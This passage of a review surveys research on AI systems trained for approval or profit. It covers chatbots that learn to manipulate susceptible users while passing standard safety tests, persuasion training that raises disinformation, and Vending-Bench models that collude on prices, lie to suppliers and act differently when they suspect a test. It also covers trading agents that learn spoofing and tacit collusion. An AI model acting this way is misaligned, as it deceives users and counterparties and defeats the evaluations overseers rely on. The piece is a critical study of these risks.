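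The researchers could be criticized for writing users who reward bad conduct and then finding bad conduct. Williams and colleagues accept that most real people who confide in a chatbot would not react like this, so they ran a version in which only a few users were susceptible. Each user came with a short background description. For susceptible users, it hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and these users approved of encouragement. For the others, it hinted at independence, and those users approved of sound advice.

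Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while advising everyone else properly. Treating the groups differently earns the most approval. If two users in a hundred approve only of encouragement and the other 98 approve only of sound advice, a model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 approvals. To get all 100, it has to tell the two groups apart. The effect also appeared when the descriptions left out the hints about gullibility.

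Behaviour this selective is hard to detect. The model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Reading a model's written reasoning was not much more helpful. When the researchers asked a trained model to think in a private scratchpad before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and sometimes it also wrote openly about manipulating the user. Williams and colleagues don't treat these notes as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer.

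### Remedies that partly failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety-training examples into every cycle. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up three quarters of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a company that relied on those scores would have concluded that the fix had worked.

A second model, GPT-4o-mini, also read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. One version of this filter used a general question about harm, another used a list of principles, and a third scored harm from 1 to 5 and rejected anything above 2. A fourth kept the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every case. In the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to discourage users from booking, for instance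 by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Travellers may never notice this influence, unlike an invented booking, which they would discover at the airport.

Better judges might not be enough, because a model trained with a filter is still rewarded for winning approval that gets past the filter, which is different from being honest. In the conversations about personal problems and politics, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline cases that got through. In the booking and advice conversations, the filter often failed to detect the problem at all.

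None of these experiments involved real users, and collecting ratings from vulnerable people would raise ethical problems. Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human raters' judgements can lead models to mislead those raters about factual and coding questions. This is milder than encouraging drug use, but the raters were real people. A model usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can't single out the gullible ones as it could with users who describe themselves.

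### Winning customers, voters and readers

A year later, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used audiences that were not designed to prefer harmful answers. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each source text, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities picked the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the version the majority chose and the reasoning it had written before that version. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each version.

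The audience saw only the finished messages, not the product description or the article, so an attractive invented detail could win votes without penalty. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

The table gives results for text feedback. The gain is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, in percentage points above 50. The last two columns give the share of messages containing misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for elections and social media).

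| Task and model | Gain | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also rose, from 27 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 per cent for Llama. The share of posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour rose too, but stayed below 2 per cent.

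The figures in the paper's abstract sound more dramatic, partly because they are relative increases. The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The latter is a rise from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. The two figures come from different versions of Llama, and the version with the 6.3-point gain had only a 5.7 per cent rise in misrepresentation. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Only the social media figures, a 7.5 per cent gain and 188.6 per cent more disinformation, describe a single model.

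With about a thousand test messages per task, changes this small could easily be due to chance. If each message is treated as an independent sample, only the increase in Qwen's disinformation on social media clearly exceeds sampling noise. Misconduct rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of misconduct, which is some evidence of a real effect, but these are not ten independent experiments. In the tenth combination, Llama's disinformation on social media fell while the model's popularity grew.

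El and Zou gave GPT-4o each message with its source text and used it to judge whether the message raised a safety concern. They checked its accuracy against human evaluators and ran it three times on every set of messages. Their examples show that even minor inventions could count as safety concerns. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description mentioned no material, and one post put the number killed in a bombing at 80 when the article said at least 78. Both details were invented, and the first could mislead a buyer, but a careless copywriter might make the same mistakes without any strategy.

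It is also unclear whether misleading content won the audience over. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more popular. El and Zou also tested Llama's pitches on people, who chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent, which confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive to human readers. But about 97 per cent of those pitches contained no misrepresentation that GPT-4o could find, so most of the improvement must have come from something else. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence that training for popularity can let falsehoods through, as it did with Qwen's posts, than that a seller has to mislead customers to win them.

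### A year with a vending machine

Unlike the two previous experiments, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has models deal with suppliers, and its Arena version adds competitors. A model runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year, starting with $500. It finds wholesalers online, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another, but each is scored individually. It is one of the few tests in which models can both compete and talk.

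The models aren't retrained during the year, so their conduct reflects earlier training and their instructions. The instructions contain nothing about lying or fixing prices. But under them, the model will be "judged solely on your bank account balance", a narrow goal that may encourage misconduct.

Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 competed in the July 2026 round, emailing under pseudonyms. Vending Times reported in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) that the models began to coordinate prices once they learned they would share a busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. In terms of the two-seller game, it persuaded its rivals to price high, then undercut them for a payoff of 14 instead of the 10 it would have received as a cartel member.

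TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. At one point Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but it later proposed setting price floors and dividing products between the machines. It also invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers. Over six games it paid customers $8.54 in refunds, and in one game it reasoned that ignoring refund emails carried no clear penalty.

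These were explicit attempts at collusion, unlike the silent price-matching in most of the simulations. But each broken agreement restored some competition, so the number of agreements is a poor measure of what customers lost.

Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 that same month. Its *System Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's most aligned to date on an automated behavioural audit. The two results need not conflict, because an audit averages over many situations and a model can do well on it while behaving badly in one particular role. Williams and colleagues' models similarly passed general tests while misleading the users who rewarded such behaviour.

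### No cartels, but more lies

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers the September round, in which three newer models each played six years alone and then played four Arena games against each other. None colluded. The change was greatest in the Claude line. Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games, but Opus 5.5 rejected collusion each of the about thirty times it considered it.

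All three still deceived suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up deliberately. By this standard, Opus 5.5 lied when it told a rival wholesaler that its supplier charged $1.00 for a soda. It was paying $1.35, and had asked for the $1.00 price but failed to get it. The wholesaler matched the false price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices.

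Grok 4.7 told one supplier that another wholesaler charged $2.45 for drinks that really cost $2.55. It also wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments in its notes. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for and went on selling stock it had promised to withdraw. It was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers.

An objective based only on the bank balance leaves room for lying, but models did not need to be dishonest to score highly. GPT-6 Astra, which never lied, has the highest average balance for a year of playing alone, at $15,515, while Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235. In the July round, GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won. (Vending Times gives $11,182 as Opus 5's winning balance, but that figure is its average from playing alone.)

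### The training left out of Opus 4.8

The most direct evidence about where this conduct comes from is a change Anthropic made earlier in 2026. In Andon Labs' tests, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and a model called Mythos Preview had all formed cartels, lied about paying refunds, and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Anthropic said it left out of Opus 4.8's training a part of Opus 4.7's training that covered business skills and resistance to adversarial agents, because that part had contributed to misbehaviour.

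Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that testers found no lies to suppliers or customers and no attempts to control competitors through their supplies. Price-fixing became less frequent but didn't disappear. In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether it might be reported for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed it, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. It also threatened competitors with price wars if they didn't keep to the agreed price.

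Opus 4.8 also became worse at business. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and it accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. One would expect these weaknesses after removing training in business skills and resistance to adversaries, so they make Anthropic's explanation more believable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 shows a similar pattern outside the vending test. The model was much more honest when acting as an agent but somewhat less resistant to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, describes the change as the deletion of business training "in the name of honesty".

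This comparison is still uncontrolled, since the two products may differ in other ways. A model that bargains less has fewer occasions to lie, so some of the improvement may come from lost skill. Reasoning effort also explains part of Opus 4.8's poor performance. The model did much better when the testers lowered this setting, probably because it then filled its context window more slowly and had to summarize the contents less often. To isolate the effect of the business training, Anthropic would have to train two models that differ only in that training and count their lies per negotiation over many runs.

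The removed training can't be the only source of collusion either, because Opus 4.8 still colluded without it. The improvement did not last. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a new Claude model that again lied to a supplier about a competing quote and planned to make a competitor dependent on its supplies. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Two equally collusive models would differ by that much about one time in ten, so these runs alone aren't enough to tell which model colludes more. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 started price collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations to collude, but GPT-5.5 never did.

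Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude, but its emails were also more than twice as likely to concern coordination. If Anthropic had restored the business training for Fable 5, its return to lying would support the company's explanation. If not, some other part of training can produce the same conduct.

### Do the models know it is a game?

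A model that knows its suppliers are simulated might lie to them without being inclined to lie to real ones, just as a poker player can bluff without committing fraud. Some of the models' reasoning supports this objection. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 defended its price-fixing by arguing that the simulation permitted messages between competitors.

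The same awareness sometimes discouraged misconduct. In another run, Opus 4.8 declined to collude because it was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs thinks this model usually refused because the simulation might be programmed to penalize misconduct, rather than for ethical reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, had explicitly cited ethics and integrity when it refused to collude. If a model holds back because of penalties, its conduct in a real business would depend on how likely it thinks it is to be caught.

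Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". But it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to induce it. Knowing that nobody would be hurt also doesn't explain this difference, since fraud in the simulation would have been harmless too. Andon Labs suggests that the model avoids conduct that is easy to detect, but warns against reading too much into one test. Another possibility is that safety training covers fraud more thoroughly than pricing.

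The clearest sign of suspicion came in November from Claude Fable 5.2. According to Andon Labs' account, relayed by the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the model recognized that it was being tested and recalled details from the benchmark's paper, such as each product's reference price and base sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible set-up and customers' complaints as test questions. It was partly right, because Andon Labs' public description of the benchmark mentions failing suppliers and demands for refunds. The model placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished twelfth.

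Suspecting a test therefore changes how a model behaves in this benchmark, but not always in the same direction, so good results are as hard to interpret as bad ones. A model that behaves honestly because it suspects a test may not behave honestly elsewhere. A model that tends to treat odd events as part of a test might also mistake a real supplier's bankruptcy for a simulated one, and its excuse that nobody gets hurt would then be false.

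The objection matters less for the training experiments. Williams and colleagues compared the same model in the same simulated conversations before and after training it on the reward, so the model could have believed the users were unreal in both cases.

Testers need real customers to find out whether the models' conduct in the vending-machine tests carries over to real trade. In a newer benchmark, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up their own businesses and compete for actual profit. One early business, Santa Picked Up, made four sales and lost $177. Another, Tacky & Bright, made no sales and lost $95. The models have had few customers to mislead because there has been so little trade.

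## Trading agents that learn to collude and to manipulate prices

A shop's competitors see only its prices, but traders on an exchange also see the orders waiting to trade, and many act on that information. A trading agent can therefore earn money by changing what other traders see.

### How a misleading order moves a market

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book. A limit order offers to buy or sell at a stated price, and it waits in the book until somebody accepts it or its owner cancels it. A market order trades immediately at the best waiting price. The spread is the gap between the highest waiting buy order (the best bid) and the lowest waiting sell order (the best ask). If the best bid is 99.99 and the best ask is 100.01, the spread is 0.02.

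Traders tend to treat an imbalance between buy and sell orders in the order book as a forecast of the price. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas measured this on Nasdaq in April 2023. They called the book buy-heavy when the best bid had more than twice as many shares as the best ask, and sell-heavy in the opposite case. Market orders to buy Apple shares arrived almost nine times as often when the book was buy-heavy as when it was sell-heavy. These orders were smaller on average, but they still added up to nearly four times as many shares.

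Spoofing exploits this habit. A spoofer who wants to sell places a large fake buy order, which makes the order book look buy-heavy and helps the spoofer sell sooner or at a better price. The risk is that somebody sells into the fake order before the spoofer cancels it, which leaves the spoofer holding even more shares.

### A profit-seeking agent that learned to spoof

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) first built a program that recognises spoofing. Byrd simulated a stock market with 1,000 traders that relied on their own valuations of the share and ten fast traders that predicted prices from the order book, then added a hand-written spoofer. The spoofer bought shares, posted buy orders just below the best bid, waited for the price to rise, then sold its shares and cancelled the orders.

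Byrd cut every trader's record into sequences of 20 actions and trained a neural network to pick out the spoofer's. The network's only inputs were whether each action was an order or a cancellation, and whether it concerned buying or selling. It missed one spoofing sequence and wrongly flagged 36 honest ones out of about 520,000 sequences held out from training. Its output is a score from 0 to 1.

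Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a Q-learning agent. Its reward was the profit from each completed trade, minus a small fee for every message to the exchange. It could buy at the current price, post a buy order slightly below it, refresh that order, cancel it, sell everything, or do nothing. The agent's state consisted of seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares, so its Q-table had at most 128 rows. This may be why ten simulated trading days were enough training, whereas the Q-learning sellers had needed hundreds of thousands of rounds.

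| Agent | Recogniser's score | Average daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest policy | 0.000 | $517 |
| Hand-written spoofing policy | 0.842 | $48,627 |
| Q-learner that could not post or cancel limit orders | 0.000 | $405 |
| Q-learner with all six actions | 0.755 | $61,764 |

The last profit figure is for buy orders of 2,500 shares. With orders of 1,500 shares, the agent made an average profit of about $121,000 a day. It also had rare but very large losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when somebody accepted its misleading orders.

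The agent had no examples of spoofing to copy, so it found the strategy by trial and error. Byrd had already confirmed that an agent could spoof at a profit in this market by running the hand-written spoofing policy in the table, which used the same six actions. The experiment therefore shows what a profit-seeking agent does in a market where spoofing is profitable, but not how many real markets are like that.

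The recogniser also measures only resemblance to one spoofer in one simulated market, so an agent that posted and cancelled many buy orders for an innocent reason might score high too. An innocent reason is less likely here because the ten traders that read the order book lost hundreds of times more to this agent than to the honest policy, while the other traders gained slightly, as they did when the hand-written spoofer was trading. The restricted Q-learner is less useful as a comparison than it seems, because its restriction also ruled out every honest use of limit orders.

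### Harmless actions in a harmful sequence

Byrd's result concerns one learning method. Cartea and colleagues instead work out what the best policy is, so that their conclusion covers any method that finds it. Their agent is a market maker, a trader that offers to buy and to sell and earns the spread between the two prices. Its reward in each step is

change in wealth − α × (shares held)²

where α measures how much the firm dislikes holding shares, whose price might fall. Three shares cost nine times as much as one, so the agent tries to return to zero. It can trade immediately, post a small limit order, post a large limit order that expires before the next step, or do nothing. None of these actions is spoofing by itself. The researchers count it as spoofing when a large order on one side of the book precedes an order on the other side.

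Their estimates for Cisco shares show why the sequence can be worthwhile. Suppose the agent holds one share and the order book is sell-heavy. A sell order has a 6.7 per cent chance of executing within five seconds, and two attempts in a row have a combined 13 per cent chance if the book stays sell-heavy. If the agent instead spends the first five seconds on a large buy order that turns the book buy-heavy, its next sell order has a 17.7 per cent chance.

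Other traders take a moment to react to the large order, so there is also an 18.5 per cent chance that somebody sells to the agent in the meantime. The model limits such a sale to one share. An agent with a high α avoids this risk, while one with a lower α accepts it.

Cartea and colleagues prove that this holds generally under three conditions. First, sell orders execute most readily in a buy-heavy book and least readily in a sell-heavy one, with the reverse for buy orders. Second, sell orders execute more readily than buy orders when the book is buy-heavy, and less readily when it is sell-heavy. Third, a large order can tilt the book. There is then always some range of α for which the best policy includes spoofing. The range shrinks as the spread narrows and disappears when the spread is zero.

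Many of the high prices in the pricing experiments came from agents that had failed to find a better policy. Here the misconduct is the better policy, so a better learner is more likely to find it.

The two conditions that compare buy orders with sell orders held for all six Nasdaq stocks in the study, whether the agent acted every five seconds, every second or every half-second. The researchers did not trade, though, so they tested market conditions and did not observe spoofing. The model also assumes that an artificial imbalance affects traders in the same way as the imbalances in the data. But an order book can turn buy-heavy because good news has arrived, and traders may then be responding to the news rather than to the imbalance.

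The assumption has some support. A survey by the Dutch financial regulator AFM, which Cartea and colleagues cite, found that order book imbalance is a key input to Dutch firms' trading algorithms. But the other traders in the model never learn to distrust large orders, as real traders might if spoofing became common.

The main version of the model also assumes that a large order always tilts the book. When the researchers relaxed this assumption, their guarantee still held for most of the stocks even if the order failed to tilt the book between a fifth and half of the time. For Cisco and Intel, it held only if the order failed at most 4 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on how often the agent acted.

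In an example with Amazon shares, the best policy used the sequence only when the agent was better off if its large order executed, because it could then quickly resell the share at a profit. *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, a set of slides from 2024, reserves the word "spoofing" for cases where the agent prefers the large order not to execute, and calls the other cases manipulation for a round-trip trade. The distinction matters where the law requires an intention to cancel.

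Cartea and colleagues also put two such agents in one market. Both started from policies that already included spoofing and kept learning by Q-learning. When both began with no shares, each used the imbalances that the other's large orders created. With Amazon shares and one-second steps, the two together produced about 52 spoofing sequences in 50 steps, compared with 40 when each traded alone. When both began with four shares, they produced about 32, compared with 44 when each traded alone. The researchers report that in that case one agent took advantage of the other's sequences, so that their large orders did not cancel each other out.

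The researchers call this coordination, but their evidence is weaker than that from the pricing experiments, because they counted sequences and did not test whether either agent would punish the other for breaking the pattern.

### Moving the price with real trades

An agent can also manipulate a price by making trades, rather than by posting orders it hopes to cancel. Many financial contracts pay out according to a benchmark, a published figure that may be calculated from recent trades. Suppose an agent holds contracts that gain $10,000 for every dollar the benchmark rises. If it overpays by $1 on each of 100 shares, it loses $100, but if those purchases lift the benchmark by five cents, its contracts gain $500.

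Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman tested this kind of scheme in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*. Their learning agent held contracts tied to a benchmark and learned to move the benchmark. Each purchase in such a scheme is genuine and may look like a mistake, since the agent loses money on it. The contracts give the agent its motive, so the result applies where a firm rewards one agent for the combined value of its trades and contracts.

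*Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) reports another scheme of this type. A genetic algorithm, which tries many candidate strategies, keeps the most profitable and varies them to produce the next generation, traded in an artificial market that included trend-followers. The algorithm learned to pump and dump. It bought to start a price rise, let the trend-followers push the price higher, and sold to them.

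Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, contrast this with a 2016 experiment by Martínez-Miranda and colleagues. Spoofing was a predefined action in that experiment, so the agent learned only when to use it.

Tsaknaki and colleagues then examine whether a trader could exploit such an opportunity with the limited data that real traders have. In their simulated market, every trade permanently moves the price by an amount proportional to v^0.1, where v is the number of shares traded. Twenty purchases of one share each push the price up by 20 units, while a single sale of 20 shares pushes it down by only about 1.35. A trader can therefore raise the price by buying slowly and then sell everything at once. Each trade also carries a cost that grows with the square of its size, so the scheme is profitable only with small trades.

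Real traders don't know the figure of 0.1 and have to estimate it from noisy prices. The study compared three kinds of trader. The first was given the whole model. The second was given the right formula but had to estimate its numbers from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. The third was a reinforcement-learning agent that was given neither the formula nor its numbers and trained on 500 round trips, each starting and ending with no shares. The table gives average profit per round trip, in ten-thousandths of a unit of money.

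| Volatility | Full knowledge | Estimates from 500 orders | Estimates from 5,000 orders | Learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 48 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 11 |
| 0.0030 | 25 | −2,562 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.0020 | 23 | −1,071 | 13 | 5 |

The scheme failed for most of the traders that relied on estimates, because the estimates were too inaccurate. At the highest volatility, estimates of the exponent from the 500 orders averaged 0.99, with a standard error of 1.88. A trader that acts on such estimates will trade in the wrong sizes and lose heavily. The learning agent did not estimate the exponent and avoided those losses. It made small but statistically detectable profits at the two lower volatilities.

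The highest volatility is the realistic one, because the researchers based it on data for Microsoft shares. At that level, no method made a detectable profit in 1,000 trials, not even the trader with full knowledge. From the reported averages and spread, that trader would need about 13,000 round trips before its profit could be distinguished from chance. So even when manipulation is possible in theory, ordinary price swings can hide the gains from anyone trying to learn it.

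It is less certain how much the learning agent discovered. The reward formula in the paper adds the value of purchases when it should subtract it, so the agent earns a reward for buying. The agent must also end with no shares, which forces a large sale in the last step. Together these push it towards buying first and selling everything at the end, whether or not it has learned that buying raises the price. Tsaknaki and colleagues note that whether the agent buys or sells first depends on the formula. When they reversed the sign, it sold first. The losses from estimation error do not depend on this formula, so they are the firmer result.

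### Informed traders that hold back

Traders in a financial market can collude by trading less, without sending any false signal. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at 100 is really worth 110. Each unit they buy raises the price by 1, and both pay the final price. If they compete, each buys 3.33 units, the price rises to 106.67, and each earns about 11.1. If each buys only 2.5 units, the price rises to 105 and each earns 12.5. But a trader whose rival buys 2.5 units can earn about 14.1 by buying 3.75, so each is tempted to buy more, just as a colluding seller is tempted to undercut.

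Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, first worked out in theory when informed traders could collude, and then replaced the traders with reinforcement-learning agents. Without communicating, the agents learned to trade less aggressively against one another and earned more than they would have by competing. Prices also became less informative. In the two-trader example, outsiders learn less about the true value of 110 from a price of 105 than from a price of 106.67. Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank forum, reports that liquidity also fell, which means that other investors found it harder to trade without moving the price.

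The agents reached this outcome by one of two routes, depending on the amount of noise, the price movements caused by people who trade for unrelated reasons. When there is little noise, an unexpectedly high price is good evidence that some informed trader has bought too much. In that case, the agents learned a price-trigger strategy, in which they trade cautiously while the price stays in the expected range and aggressively for a time after it leaves that range. This is a form of reward-punishment strategy in which the price serves as a proxy for the rival's action. Dou told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that because of such penalties "no one will trade too aggressively relative to others".

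With a lot of noise, the agents can no longer tell from the price who bought too much, so they cannot use this punishment to deter competition. Their profits stayed high anyway because of a bias in how they learn, which Goldstein calls "over-pruning".

Such a bias can arise from the Q-learning rule. Suppose a large trade earns 14 on average and a small one earns 12, and the agent's estimates start at those values. In an unlucky round, noise reduces the profit from the large trade by 40 and from the small one by 20. With a learning rate of 0.15, and ignoring future profits, one unlucky round with each lowers the estimates to 8 for the large trade and 9 for the small one. The agent now prefers the small trade and keeps making it, so that estimate recovers towards 12. The estimate for the large trade stays near 8 because the agent has almost stopped trying it. A lucky round has a less lasting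 effect, because the agent repeats a trade it overrates and soon corrects the estimate. Over time, agents tend to abandon large trades that are more profitable on average.

Goldstein labels the two routes "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". Dou and colleagues count both as collusion, and Dou (2025) defines AI collusion broadly, as coordination that algorithms learn to achieve and maintain without agreement, communication or even intention. Only the price-trigger strategy meets the stricter definition that Harrington uses for sellers, because the bias is a learning failure in which no agent holds back for fear of how its rivals will react. Other investors lose either way. A trader with a better learning method could profit from its rivals' bias, but under a price-trigger strategy its rivals would respond to the attempt.

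### Speculators that plan a bubble

The agents in that experiment reacted to current conditions. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026), Dou and the same co-authors give the agents an explicit planning module to anticipate how today's trades will change the market they face later. The market also contains positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, and arbitrageurs, who have limited means to trade against mispricing.

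The planning agents learned to exploit the trend-chasers together. They bought aggressively at the same time, starting a rise that the trend-chasers extended, and then coordinated their selling at inflated prices. They could also do the reverse and drive a price below its true value. Mizuta's single algorithm found a similar pump and dump, but here several agents had to cooperate over time without communicating.

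Dou describes two obstacles that ordinary price collusion does not face. The first is that a plan both speculators favoured at the start is no longer in their interest once the bubble is large, because each wants to sell a little before the other. Suppose each holds shares bought at 100, and trend-chasers have pushed the price to 110. The first to sell gets close to 110, and that sale lowers the price the other gets. The second obstacle is that punishment is weak, because when no large bubble forms, it is hard to penalise a speculator that didn't do its part.

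In the simulations, the agents overcame both obstacles when positive-feedback trading was strong. They used what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules, and their trading made prices considerably more fragile.

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) credits De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann with showing that rational speculators may amplify the trades of trend-chasers instead of correcting them. It derives the same result for learning agents in a market where a formula sets the price. The planning agents therefore rediscovered a strategy that economists had already predicted for people, which makes the finding easier to believe but less specific to AI. The new element is their coordination, which they learned without communicating.

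### What is known from live markets

The agents in these experiments learned in simulated markets. Cartea and colleagues used real data to estimate how readily orders execute, and Tsaknaki and colleagues used real data to set a realistic level of volatility, but no agent in either study traded on an exchange. None of these works documents a learning agent that discovered manipulation or collusion by itself in a live financial market.

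Goldstein argues that simulation is a better guide here than laboratory experiments with people, because a student may behave differently from a professional trader, while a simulation can use the same kind of algorithm that a firm would. This is a fair point about the agents but not about the rest of the market, because the trend-chasers, the noise and the traders who react to the order book are simple rules that researchers wrote, and the profits in these experiments come mostly from them. Goldstein also reports early theoretical work suggesting that human traders may still have an advantage over AI traders in many cases.

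The conditions for such conduct exist outside the laboratory. Byrd notes that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including one with a record settlement of $920 million. According to Dou's slides, a Nasdaq trading system approved by the US Securities and Exchange Commission uses reinforcement learning. Nobody has publicly shown a case of a reinforcement learning system spoofing in a real market.

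The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Public market data do not identify traders, so an outsider cannot tell whether the large buy order, its cancellation and the sale came from the same trader. Goldstein cites limited data as a reason researchers have turned to simulations. An exchange or regulator that can identify traders could reconstruct the sequence, but would need the firm's records to learn whether a person wrote the strategy or an agent found it.

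## Competition law when no one agreed to fix prices

US authorities prosecute cartels under section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy that unreasonably restrains trade. The EU equivalent, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, covers agreements between firms, decisions by their trade associations, and concerted practices. Both rules require at least two parties to have reached some kind of understanding, so a firm can't break either one alone, however high its prices. Learning agents can keep prices high without anyone reaching such an understanding.

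### Why parallel prices are lawful

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road and always charge the same price. Competition could explain this, because they buy the same fuel at the same cost. Fear of a price war could explain it too, if each owner knows that the other would match a price cut within the hour. Both situations are lawful, and US lawyers call the second conscious parallelism.

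To win a section 1 case, a plaintiff has to show a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", as the Third Circuit put it in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026). Direct proof is rare, so courts accept circumstantial evidence, but parallel prices alone are not enough. The plaintiff also needs "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone, or signs of a traditional conspiracy. Once a plaintiff has proved that competitors agreed on prices, US courts do not consider the agreement's effect on the market or the parties' intent, so the case tends to depend on whether there was an agreement.

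EU law draws a similar line. In 1972, the EU Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination in which firms, without reaching an agreement, knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Firms may still adapt intelligently to what their competitors do. In its 1993 *Wood Pulp* ruling, the court held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation for them.

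The American lawyer Donald Turner defended this position in 1962, arguing that a court would have no sensible order to make against conscious parallelism. It can't order a petrol station to ignore the price at the station across the road, and if it ordered the owner to charge less, it would have to decide how much less and keep checking. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that a seller who raises its price expecting others to follow has in effect made an offer, which the others accept by following. US courts have mostly sided with Turner.

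The law therefore regulates how rivals arrive at high prices, and mostly not the prices themselves. In the two-seller game at the start, the sellers would be acting legally if they reached the high price by watching each other, but could go to prison if they agreed on it by talking.

### Software that carries out a cartel

The easiest cases are those in which people agree on prices and software carries out the agreement. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, with fixing prices. He had agreed on prices with other sellers and written code that made pricing software apply them. In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined the online seller Trod, which had agreed with a competitor not to undercut each other's poster prices on Amazon's UK site. The two sellers used repricing software to carry out the agreement. Neither case needed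 a new legal theory, because people had made the agreement before the software set a price.

It is harder to tell whether rivals have agreed on anything when each independently takes its prices from the same vendor. Two US appeals courts have reached opposite results on this question in cases about hotels that used Cendyn's software.

### Hotels in Las Vegas

The first ruling was the Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025). Hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had licensed a Cendyn program that recommended room prices at least once a day. According to the guests who sued, Cendyn advertised that clients accepted its recommendations 90 per cent of the time.

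The guests originally made two claims. The first was that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its prices. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the vendor is the hub, each competitor is a spoke, and an agreement between the competitors is the rim. The trial court found too little evidence of such an agreement, and the guests dropped this claim on appeal. Their remaining claim was that the hotels' separate licences, taken together, had raised prices.

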